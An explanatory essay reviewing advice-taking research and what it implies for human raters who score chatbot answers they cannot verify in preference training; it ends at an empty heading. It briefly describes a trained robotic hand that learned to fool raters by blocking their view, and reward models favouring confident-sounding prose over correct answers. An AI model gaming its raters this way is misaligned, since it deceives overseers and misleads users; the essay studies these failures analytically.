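# How people rate AI advice they cannot check: what research on advice-taking shows

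## Judges, advisors and raters: the background

Research on advice-taking, a branch of the psychology of judgment, studies how people use someone else's opinion when forming their own, often when they cannot check whether that opinion is correct. AI developers now put many people in much the same situation by asking them to read a chatbot's answers and mark the better ones, then training the chatbot on those marks. The older experiments may therefore help predict what kind of answer people will rate highly when they cannot check it.

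One task in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of test tasks from a company that sells AI training data, involves a tax question. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual American rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement, but it didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a good deal if the sale were delayed.

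A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares AI answers for training or evaluation, might see this answer beside a second one that mentions the August deadline. A rater who has never sold a home couldn't tell from reading the second answer whether the deadline was its most useful sentence or a rule the chatbot made up. To check, the rater would need to know the rule and whether any exception applies. The rater would then have to count back five years from August 2027 to August 2022, which is exactly two years before Anna left.

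Real raters are sometimes given questions beyond their knowledge. Contractors at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Their instructions, as quoted by Android Authority, used to let them skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024 the press reported that Google had withdrawn this option. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their field. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* singled out healthcare as a concern. Google replied that the contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If so, the ratings serve more to measure the chatbot than to train it.

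Raters can also have little time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which retold a Bloomberg investigation of work on Gemini's predecessor Bard, reported pay as low as $14 an hour and sometimes as little as three minutes per answer. All of this is journalism about one company, and it is at least two years old. At least part of the workforce has since become more qualified. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes corporate professionals between jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees doing AI training work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked OpenAI documents that people also still read ordinary users' conversations. A tax accountant would probably spot Anna's missing deadline, but would be no better placed than a lay rater to judge two answers about chemotherapy.

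### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard laboratory version of advice-taking goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that they wanted to fill a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly dealt with members of equal standing, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Advice fits neither description, because one person decides and the others only recommend. Sniezek and Buckley called the first person the judge and the others advisors.

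In its usual form the experiment runs like this:

1. The judge answers a question alone, for example by estimating the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees the estimate of an advisor, who has made it independently.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first.

From these numbers researchers compute the weight of advice, which measures how far the judge moved towards the advisor:

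$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose the judge first says 400 km, the advisor says 600 km, and the judge settles on 460 km. The weight is (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.3. A judge who stays at 400 scores 0 and one who adopts 600 scores 1. Values outside that range are possible but rare. For example, a judge who moves away from the advice to 380 scores −0.1. If the advisor also says 400, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the measure cannot be used when advice confirms the judge's first estimate.

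The measure has other limits. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) object that it tracks only the point estimate and misses changes in the uncertainty around it. A judge who hears "410", stays at 400 and now feels much surer has used the advice, yet she scores 0. When the task is a choice between options, researchers cannot measure how far the judge moved toward the advice, so they use the share of decisions in which her final choice matched it. Treffenstädt notes that this measure is coarse unless the judge works through many tasks. Most of what people ask a chatbot is closer to a choice or an essay than to a numerical estimate.

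How much weight should advice get? Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive an answer for the simple case in which both estimates are independent and scatter without bias around the truth. If $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma_A^2$ that of the advisor's, the best weight for the advice is

$$\frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

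If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, this gives the advice a weight of 0.5, so the judge should average the two estimates. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the weight rises to 0.75. In practice, judges tend to give advice too little weight, which Treffenstädt counts among the most robust findings in the field.

A judge can get the weight somewhat wrong and still get most of the benefit of the advice. Suppose the judge in the 0.75 case wrongly believes that she and the advisor are equally accurate, and averages their estimates. By the same model, her error variance falls to a third of what it was, compared with a quarter at the best weight. But she still needs some idea of who is more accurate. The formula doesn't provide this, so she has to guess it from what she can see of the advisor and the advice.

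*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles and found that about four in five used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, the judge and the advisor are strangers who never meet, the decision takes minutes, the judge gets the advice without asking for it, and the only stake is a small payment for accuracy. Often the "advisor" is just a list of numbers from a computer or from earlier participants. In the field studies, which look mostly at managers, the two sides usually know each other, the decision can take months, and reputations are at risk. The experiments are a poor model of two colleagues talking, but a rather better model of someone reading text from a chatbot, who also has only the advice and no relationship with its source.

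### From ratings to a trained model

Preference training means training a model to produce answers that raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps.

In a comparison, the chatbot writes two answers to the same question and a rater marks the one they judge better. Casper and colleagues write the rater's feedback as $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the rater, $x_i$ is the material the rater sees and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. The formula has no separate term for whether the answer is true, so truth can influence the rating only through something the rater notices or already knows.

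**Reward model.** Developers then train a second model on the marks, so that it predicts which answers raters will prefer. It gives each answer a number, the reward. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

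In the last step, optimisation, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get a high average reward, usually with a penalty if it drifts too far from the model they started with. The reward model scores these answers, which no rater has read. Developers often repeat the three steps.

A robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues cite illustrates the risk. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where raters could not distinguish it from a hand that was reaching for the object. Even careful raters could make this mistake, because the images did not show depth.

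### Why nobody checks

Advice can be uncheckable for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Recipients could check some advice by spending time or money. Anna's residence rule is public, and an hour of reading or an accountant's fee would settle the matter. Casper and colleagues point out that information can be available to raters in principle but out of reach in practice because of the research needed. Extra time alone may not be enough. They cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which raters missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

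People can check other advice only by waiting. If a doctor predicts that a patient's back pain will clear up within six weeks, the patient can't confirm it by reading that day, but will know after six weeks.

Some advice can never be checked, because following it removes the alternative needed for comparison. If Anna sells in October, she will not find out what the January buyer would have paid. Much advice about careers, marriages and lawsuits is like this.

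These distinctions mostly don't matter to a rater, though. The patient gets outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards whether the advice was right. The rater finished the task weeks earlier and won't learn the result unless the developer arranges for it to come back. The distinctions still matter to the developer, who can pay for an expert or a search in the tax case and wait six weeks in the medical one, but neither approach would help with Anna's imaginary January buyer.

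### Why it is reasonable to go by cues

People who cannot check whether advice is correct can still see features such as confident wording, a precise number or agreement with a second source. Psychologists call these features cues. The idea comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people perceive a hidden quantity through cues that relate to it imperfectly. Cue validity is how well a cue actually predicts the hidden quantity, which here is the correctness of the advice. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews the lens model's later use in research on disagreement.

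An invented example shows how much a modest cue can do. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's answers are right, and that confident wording appears on 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 48 | 16 | 64 | 75% |
| No confident wording | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

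So a rater who knows nothing about the subject can still learn something from an answer's tone. If she compares one right and one wrong answer, picks the one that sounds confident, and tosses a coin when both or neither do, she will be correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% with no cue. It would be odd to call this a bias, since she would lose information by ignoring tone.

The 75% depends on how often a particular source sounds confident when it is right (80%) and when it is wrong (40%). If 80% of the wrong answers sounded confident too, a confident answer would be right only 60% of the time, the same as any other answer from that source. Preference training is one of the things that can change these proportions.

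The rater also doesn't have the table, so she has to learn how valid the cue is some other way, most obviously from experience. Collins, Percy and colleagues (2011), in *Integrating Advice and Experience*, found that when people had only advice to rely on, they learned which sources were reliable in much the same way as they learn what other cues are worth. This learning needs feedback. A rater who gets none presumably judges confidence by what it has meant among the people she knows, where a colleague who sounds sure and turns out to be wrong loses some standing and so has a reason to be careful. Nothing comparable restrains a chatbot's wording unless its developers build it in.

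### How a rater differs from a judge

All this makes the judge-advisor experiment a useful model of rating, but the fit is loose in several places.

A rater usually has no first answer of her own. The weight of advice then cannot even be computed, and the judge's familiar habit of clinging to an initial estimate has nothing to cling to. That could be an advantage. In three studies by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people who had not formed an opinion beforehand made better use of other people's estimates than those who had, though they felt less confident about the result. One should therefore be careful about carrying over the finding that people underweight advice. It concerns people who already have a view, and a rater with no view might well lean too far the other way. (On politics or diet, of course, raters do arrive with opinions.)

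She also has no stake in the outcome. Anna may lose a large tax exclusion, and even the student in the laboratory loses a small bonus if her estimate is poor. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often pay raters per example, which rewards speed. Some raters do have a stake in agreeing with researchers. OpenAI says it selected raters partly for their agreement with researchers' judgments, which gives raters a reason to anticipate what the researcher would say. When the researcher knows the subject, anticipating the researcher's answer amounts to giving the right one.

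A judge compares one piece of advice with her own opinion, while a rater has two answers and can compare their length, tone and detail. If the answers contradict each other, the rater learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. A judge with a single advisor may never suspect that the advice is wrong. Experiments that ask people to choose between two advisors are therefore closer to the rater's task than experiments that measure how far people shift their opinions towards one advisor's.

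Last, the rater produces a score, while the judge makes a decision. A judge who has doubts can move her estimate part of the way, from 400 km to 460 km. In a plain comparison the rater has to pick one answer, and the data don't show whether she picked it because she knew the tax code or because she had a faint impression of competence. Her mistake also affects more people than the judge's does, because the reward model is trained on it, along with similar mistakes by everyone who relied on the same cue, and then influences answers to people whose questions she never saw.

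## Perceived quality, actual quality and the use of advice

A rating records what someone thinks of an answer. Developers who train on ratings assume that good advice gets high ratings and that people who get good advice end up better off. Judge-advisor experiments show how strongly the apparent quality of advice affects its use, and a few recent chatbot experiments have also looked at what people did afterwards.

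### How far people move towards advice

The first meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments pooled 346 estimates of the weight of advice, drawn from 53 articles with 129 independent data sets and 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice, a weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Judges who are no more accurate than their advisors should move halfway, and psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting.

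The true average may be somewhat lower. The spread of results suggests that studies with low weights are missing from the literature. Researchers also usually raise the average by recording a 0, instead of the negative number the formula would give, when a judge moves away from the advice. Responses also vary widely. Across more than 100,000 judgments from 49 such studies, compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies judges rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised.

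The review by Kämmer and colleagues lists many explanations for the discounting. The judge knows her own reasons but not the advisor's. She may not realise that averaging two estimates cancels some of the error in each. She may not have wanted advice, or may fear looking incompetent if she takes it. She may also distrust the advisor, but the other explanations apply equally to advice she thinks is good.

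Under the simple model from the previous section, the habit is also cheap. If the judge gives the advice a weight of $w$, her error variance becomes

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_J^2 + w^2\sigma_A^2$$

If the advisor is as accurate as she is, giving the advice a weight of 0.39 leaves her with 52% of her original error variance, compared with 50% at the best weight. Misjudging who the advisor is can add much more error.

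### Does only perceived quality matter?

In the experiments behind the meta-analysis, researchers often described the advisor to judges. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisors described as weak, such as novices. They moved 37% towards advice from advisors described neutrally, such as "another participant", and 48% towards expert advice or the average of many earlier answers.

Suppose that the advisor's errors are in fact typically twice as large as the judge's, so that their variance is four times hers. If her own error variance is 1, the formula gives:

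| What the judge believes about the advisor | Weight she gives the advice | Her error variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Expert | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| The truth, used perfectly | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A judge who thinks a poor advisor is a novice benefits from his estimates, but one who thinks he is an expert does worse with the same estimates than if she had ignored them.

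The meta-analysis went further, concluding that only the perceived accuracy of the advisor, and not the actual accuracy of the advice, uniquely predicted how much people used the advice. Its results don't quite support this. Actual accuracy did predict use when tested alone, but the researchers left it out of the joint model because they could code it for only 35% of the effects. In that model, perceived quality still predicted use after accounting for whether the question had a definite answer and whether judges earned money for accuracy. It therefore remains open whether actual accuracy also predicts use once perceived quality is accounted for.

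The usual experiment also gives the judge little way to tell how accurate the advice is. She sees a number, and in 111 of the 129 data sets she dealt with the advisor only through a computer. Unless she knows something about the distance between the two cities, a good estimate looks much like a bad one. She has more to judge by when the advice comes with reasons. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), described in *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and few people adopted the badly justified advice. This suggests that people don't accept just any advice, but it doesn't show that they detect quality, because a fluent but wrong justification might well have persuaded them. In contrast, Kämmer and colleagues report two experiments in which people used transparently poor advice.

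The meta-analysis is also unclear about whether people give weak advisors less weight than neutral ones. In the joint model they did (p = 0.037), but the discussion treats the two weights, 32% and 37%, as no different. It suggests that people treat an average advisor like a bad one because the risk of bad advice matters more to them than the chance of good advice. When the researchers correct for studies that may be missing, the weights become 29% for weak advisors, 36% for neutral ones and 41% for experts. An expert label then adds only five points over a neutral one, while a poor label takes away seven. That correction may be unnecessary, since a separate test found no significant bias within any of the three groups. Labels clearly affect how much weight people give advice, but there is only weak support for the idea that people treat average advisors like bad ones.

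The researchers also could not test the effect of an advisor's confidence, because too few of the studies recorded it. This gap is awkward for AI advice, and the existing evidence on confidence comes from experiments that studied only that cue.

### Which cues people go by

Kämmer and colleagues cover a wider range of cues, though they summarise studies one by one and do not pool the numbers. Their findings about advisors look roughly like this:

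| What the judge can see | Effect on her use of the advice |
|---|---|
| Status or a good record | More use |
| Abstract wording or a precise number | More use, because people read both as signs of expertise |
| Confidence | More use, though a confident advisor who proves wrong loses credibility |
| Several advisors who agree | More use |
| Distance from her own opinion | Most use when the advice is neither very close nor very far away |
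| Similarity to herself | More use, especially in matters of taste |
| Apparent honesty | More use; suspected bias does more damage than suspected error |
| The kind of reason given | Formal analysis usually does better than intuition |
| A price | More use of advice she had to pay for |
| A declared conflict of interest | Sometimes more use |

Most of these habits are sensible enough when people take advice from each other, but the one in the last row is an exception. Some judges took the declaration as a sign of expertise, and others worried that turning the advice down would look like an accusation. A warning can therefore make people more likely to follow the advice.

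The review excludes advice from algorithms, so the table is at best a list of things to test in AI. Some rows, such as coming from the same town as the user, have no obvious counterpart for a chatbot. Others carry over easily, because a chatbot can produce a precise figure or something that reads like formal analysis whether or not it has calculated anything.

Advice helps on the whole. In estimation tasks, a single piece of advice reduces error by about 20%. Advice also tends to make judges more confident, and in several studies their confidence rose even though their accuracy did not. A judge's feeling that advice helped is therefore weak evidence that it made her more accurate.

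### Rating advice, following it and gaining from it

Researchers often use one of three measures as a stand-in for the others: how highly people rate advice, whether they follow it, and whether it leaves them better off. Anna, the condo owner, might give five stars to an answer about her tax deadline, sell on a different date because her buyer insists, and pay no more tax than she would have without the advice.

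The clearest case of ratings not matching behaviour is an experiment on charity. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They knew which kind of advisor they would get, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

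Participants rated the AI advisor higher than human advisors for trustworthiness, convincingness and advice quality, each by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. For trustworthiness, they gave the AI 5.6 on a seven-point scale and human advisors 4.4. Donations hardly reflected these ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

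The advice may still have had an effect. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only about two to six times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. An average can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions, and a few people changed their planned donation by more than £50. But most of the result has a fairly simple explanation, which is that the two kinds of advisor recommended much the same thing. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human ones £35.90. The participants were rating a difference in how the advisors talked.

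The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote 65. The AI also more often supplied facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendation. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and over a third of the people who talked to one did not believe that they had talked to a human. The high ratings may therefore have been fair as an assessment of the conversation, but they were a poor guide to what people would do with their money. The experiment couldn't measure whether the advice was beneficial, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

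#### People who follow advice without gaining much

In other experiments people acted on the advice, but a benefit is hard to find. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. The participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

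A portfolio is a list of eleven percentages, so the usual weight of advice does not apply directly. Choi and colleagues generalise it. Let $g$ be the list of changes that would turn the participant's portfolio into the AI's, and $\Delta$ the list of changes she actually makes. Then

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\Delta \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

This measure counts only the part of her revision that moves towards the recommendation, as a share of the whole distance between her first portfolio and the recommended one. With one number instead of eleven, it is the same as the ordinary formula. The average weight was 0.41, very close to the 0.39 from experiments that mostly used human advice. Four in five participants revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation.

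The advice influenced people's choices, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in their final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation ended with an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher than those who saw the conservative one, and with volatility 2.1 points higher. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe investment by the volatility, did not detectably differ between the groups.

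Everyone in this experiment received advice, which limits what it can show about whether advice helps. Sharpe ratios rose slightly on average after people saw a recommendation, but the gain disappears if one assumes that the products' returns are modestly correlated (0.2) instead of independent.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-being trial with a control group. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked with the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and the figure was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. However, their well-being was no better than the control group's, and immediately after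 the conversation it had been slightly worse.

People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but so did people in the control group who followed advice about hobbies. The difference therefore doesn't show that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

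Right after the conversation, participants in the trial also rated the advice on qualities such as how concrete, safe and valuable it was. None of these ratings predicted whether they later followed the advice, but their stated intention to follow it did, and so did how surprising they found it. The other ratings may still matter, because intention seems to have been in the same statistical model. If people intend to follow advice because they find it valuable, intention will absorb most of what the value rating could have predicted.

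#### When every measure is a rating

Some studies appear to measure whether people use or benefit from advice, but they only ask participants about this on the same questionnaire as the quality ratings. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote each piece of advice in three styles while keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. The 285 American participants rated the financial-planner style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, including whether they would feel comfortable following the advice. This preference mostly held even when no label showed where the advice came from.

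A second paper, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), apparently on the same experiment, examines how participants' answers relate to one another. A statistical model based on their other judgments, including trust, explained 83% of the variation in intended reliance. This figure may overstate how well ratings predict actual use, because people gave all these answers within minutes, about a fictional person's money, and someone who has just called a piece of advice trustworthy will probably not add that she would ignore it. Maier and colleagues recorded both ratings of trust and a decision involving money. The AI received much higher trust ratings, but they detected no difference in donations.

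Asking raters about benefit has the same weakness. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compare chatbot answers with highly rated Reddit replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The raters did not know which was which. They preferred the chatbot answers, and by a wider margin when they ranked the answers by likely long-term benefit. The benefit ranking is a forecast by people who know something about advice, and it may be a good one, but nobody checked what happened to the people who had asked.

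### What a training signal made of ratings contains

In preference training, the reward model learns only from ratings. Developers can hope that people also follow the advice they rate highly and benefit from it, but the experiments above give little reason to assume so.

In the financial-advice experiment, participants rated the overall quality of advice 0.27 standard deviations higher in the planner's style than in the AI style, although the recommendation was the same. If the ratings for each style were normally distributed with equal spread and carried over to side-by-side comparisons, raters would prefer the planner's style about 58% of the time. By the reward formula in the previous section, that preference corresponds to a reward roughly 0.3 points higher. Some of this difference may be deserved, since participants also found the planner's version easier to read, and people can use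 advice better when they understand it. But a reward model trained on such comparisons would give higher rewards to prose that sounds like a planner's, even when the recommendation is bad.

The pension experiment suggests that rewarding a chatbot when people follow its advice is not a better approach. Participants moved towards the recommendation whether it was aggressive, with 30% of the money in one of the two most volatile products, or conservative, with 5% there. The chatbot would have been rewarded in both cases. It would learn to influence people, which is useful only if its advice is already good.

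Researchers can also judge the advice against an outside standard. Taha Choukhmane, whose research appears in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, found that people who followed AI advice would move closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. The AI did less well at adjusting spending after a change in income and at actively rebalancing a portfolio. This measure has the advantage of not relying on raters' impressions. But it depends on the economic models being right and on people doing what the AI suggests, and the pension participants moved less than halfway towards the advice they received, on average.

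Ratings can still reflect the parts of quality that readers can see. Maier's participants preferred an advisor that gave them more facts and more reasons, and in the experiment by Landes and colleagues bad reasoning put people off. Problems arise when a developer takes higher ratings as evidence that the parts readers can't see have also improved.

### Why the underuse of advice does not make raters sceptics

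In the laboratory, people move only 39% of the way towards advice, but this doesn't imply that raters mark down whatever they cannot verify. If they did, that would give some protection against advice that sounds impressive but is wrong.

A low weight reflects how the judge ranks the advice against her own opinion, so she can think the advisor excellent and still give his advice less than half the weight because she rates herself slightly higher. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio beat the AI's on both return and risk, but only 3% had one that did. Participants who wrongly believed this moved less towards the recommendation, though they stated the belief only after deciding and may have been justifying their choice. Most raters have no first answer to defend, and in studies that Kämmer and colleagues review, people without one ended up closer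 to the advisor's estimate.

The type of question also affects how much people discount advice. Discounting is strongest in numerical estimates, and the evidence for it is weaker when people choose between options. In an experiment by Leong and Zaki (2018), included in the review, participants forecast whether a stock would rise or fall. They relied on their advisors more than the advisors' records justified, and were slow to correct their optimism. In the meta-analysis, judges with a neutrally described advisor moved 35% of the way toward the advice when the question had a definite answer, but 55% when it was subjective or uncertain. Much of the advice raters read is on subjective questions, such as what to do about a career or a difficult sister.

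Even a rater's genuine scepticism may not show up in the data, because only the difference between the two answers' rewards counts. If she distrusts chatbots in general and takes two points off both answers, the difference and her choice stay the same. Her doubts affect training only when she marks one answer down more than the other, for example the one that admits it might be wrong.

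## Confidence as a cue to quality

People who rate an answer lower because it sounds doubtful are using what psychologists call the confidence heuristic. They assume that an advisor who sounds surer knows more and is right more often. How well this works with a chatbot depends on which kinds of doubt lower their ratings and how closely the confidence in the chatbot's wording matches its accuracy.

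### Why confidence persuades

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995, using game theory. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and much preferred the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava and Ben would both enjoy the Thai food more, and both would rather eat together than apart. If Ava sounds more confident than Ben, he is better off accepting her choice, even if she never mentions her sister.

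Confidence is a useful cue to the quality of advice only if people express it roughly in proportion to what they know, and if the adviser and the person being advised want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may confidently promise that a car will last five more years, but he wants a sale and the customer wants a working car, so the customer has little reason to rely on his confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested whether better-informed people are more confident and therefore more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite picture, and partners could talk but not show each other their pictures. On most trials, one partner's picture closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. In a pilot study, people working alone chose the intended face 73% of the time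 with a good picture and 7% with a poor one, so the partner with the good picture did know more. The pairs' earnings depended on both partners' choices. As the heuristic predicts, the better-informed partner tended to be more confident and to persuade the other.

A later experiment with geometric shapes found similar effects whether pairs talked face to face or typed messages. Voice and posture therefore can't explain much of the effect, which is one reason to expect it with chatbots too. The better-informed partner also tended to suggest an answer first, and going first may itself have been persuasive. A chatbot nearly always suggests an answer first, whether or not it has good evidence.

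### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Confidence was a useful cue in those experiments because the researchers had given one partner better evidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, looked at what happens when the more confident advisor is no better. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning his stated chances roughly matched how often he was right, and the other was overconfident. In a hypothetical case where both advisors lean the right way on 18 of 24 stocks, one who says he is about 75% sure each time is well calibrated, and one who says he is 95% sure is overconfident.

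In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* reports that both advisors made predictions about 24 stocks and got the same number right, yet two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one and a third preferred the calibrated one. The students also thought the overconfident advisor knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence raised the number of stocks they thought he had predicted correctly. The hiring decisions were imaginary, with no money at stake.

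Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared confidence with other reasons for following an expert. They measured five things:

- the judge's trust in the advisor
- the advisor's confidence
- the advisor's accuracy
- any earlier relationship between the two
- the judge's power to set the advisor's pay

Judges matched the advisor's answer more often when they trusted the advisor and when the advisor was confident. In a stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit, advisor confidence was the only significant predictor of the five. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, notes that these advisors' average confidence was about 10% higher than their average accuracy.

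Trust may still matter. If judges trust confident advisors more, the two predictors overlap, and a stepwise procedure tends to keep the stronger one and drop the other. The result for accuracy is more worrying, because these questions had right answers, as many questions to chatbots do.

Human advisors also seem to learn that confidence wins influence. Woo describes experiments by Hertz and colleagues (2017) in which participants competed with a rival advisor for influence over a judge and became more overconfident after the judge had chosen the rival. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that when judges could see both an advisor's confidence and accuracy, the advisor's credibility depended on how well the two matched, but a rater usually sees only the confidence.

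### Doubt about the event and doubt about oneself

A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain is expressing doubt, but few people would think she is bad at her job. More would think so if she said she wasn't sure she had read the charts correctly.

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) varied how certain the advice was and, separately, how confident the advisor sounded. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

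An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes many of the results by wording. Together the two summaries give roughly this picture:

| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a flat prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think…" | Lower |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Lower |
| The Cubs "are more likely to win" | No lower |
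| A range of total points, such as 197 to 217 | No lower |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "I am very confident that…" | Higher |

Participants also followed the uncertain advice at least as often as the certain advice. In one of the later studies, over 80% chose an advisor who gave approximate chances rather than one who made flat predictions, regardless of which advisor came first.

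This finding does not necessarily contradict Price and Stone, because the two papers made different comparisons. Price and Stone's advisors both gave probabilities, and the students preferred the more extreme ones. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a prediction stated without one. They also found that people's preference for uncertain advice grew as the stated probability rose. People might therefore prefer an advisor who gives a team an 85% chance to one who says 60% or one who simply says the team will win.

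The distinction between the two kinds of doubt does not fully explain the ratings. "Probably" lowered them even though it is about the game, while "more likely", which means nearly the same thing, did not. "I am 57% confident" did not lower them either, even though it is about the speaker. Some of the benefit may have come from the numbers themselves, since people often read a precise figure as a sign of expertise.

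In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people acted on uncertain advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who made their own forecasts and then saw an advisor's. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the interval were more likely to follow the advisor's forecast, although the difference was not always statistically significant. In ten of the studies the advice supposedly came from a statistical model, which makes the result more relevant to AI advice than most of this literature. People may follow advice with an interval more often because the interval helps them see when their own guess is far off.

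All of this evidence is about forecasts, mostly in sport, where everyone knows that the favourite sometimes loses. Many questions people ask chatbots have answers that somebody could look up. If a chatbot told Anna, the condo owner from the first section, that there was a 70% chance her sale met the residence requirement, the uncertainty would be about whether it had the rule right, because her dates are already fixed. Rude (2023) predicted that ranges would make experts more credible when an outcome is random and less credible when it is knowable. But in five experiments by Woo, people paid little attention to whether an advisor's wording suited the type of uncertainty. It is therefore unclear whether people would accept a chatbot's uncertainty about tax law as readily as a forecaster's uncertainty about baseball.

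### Who is impressed by confidence

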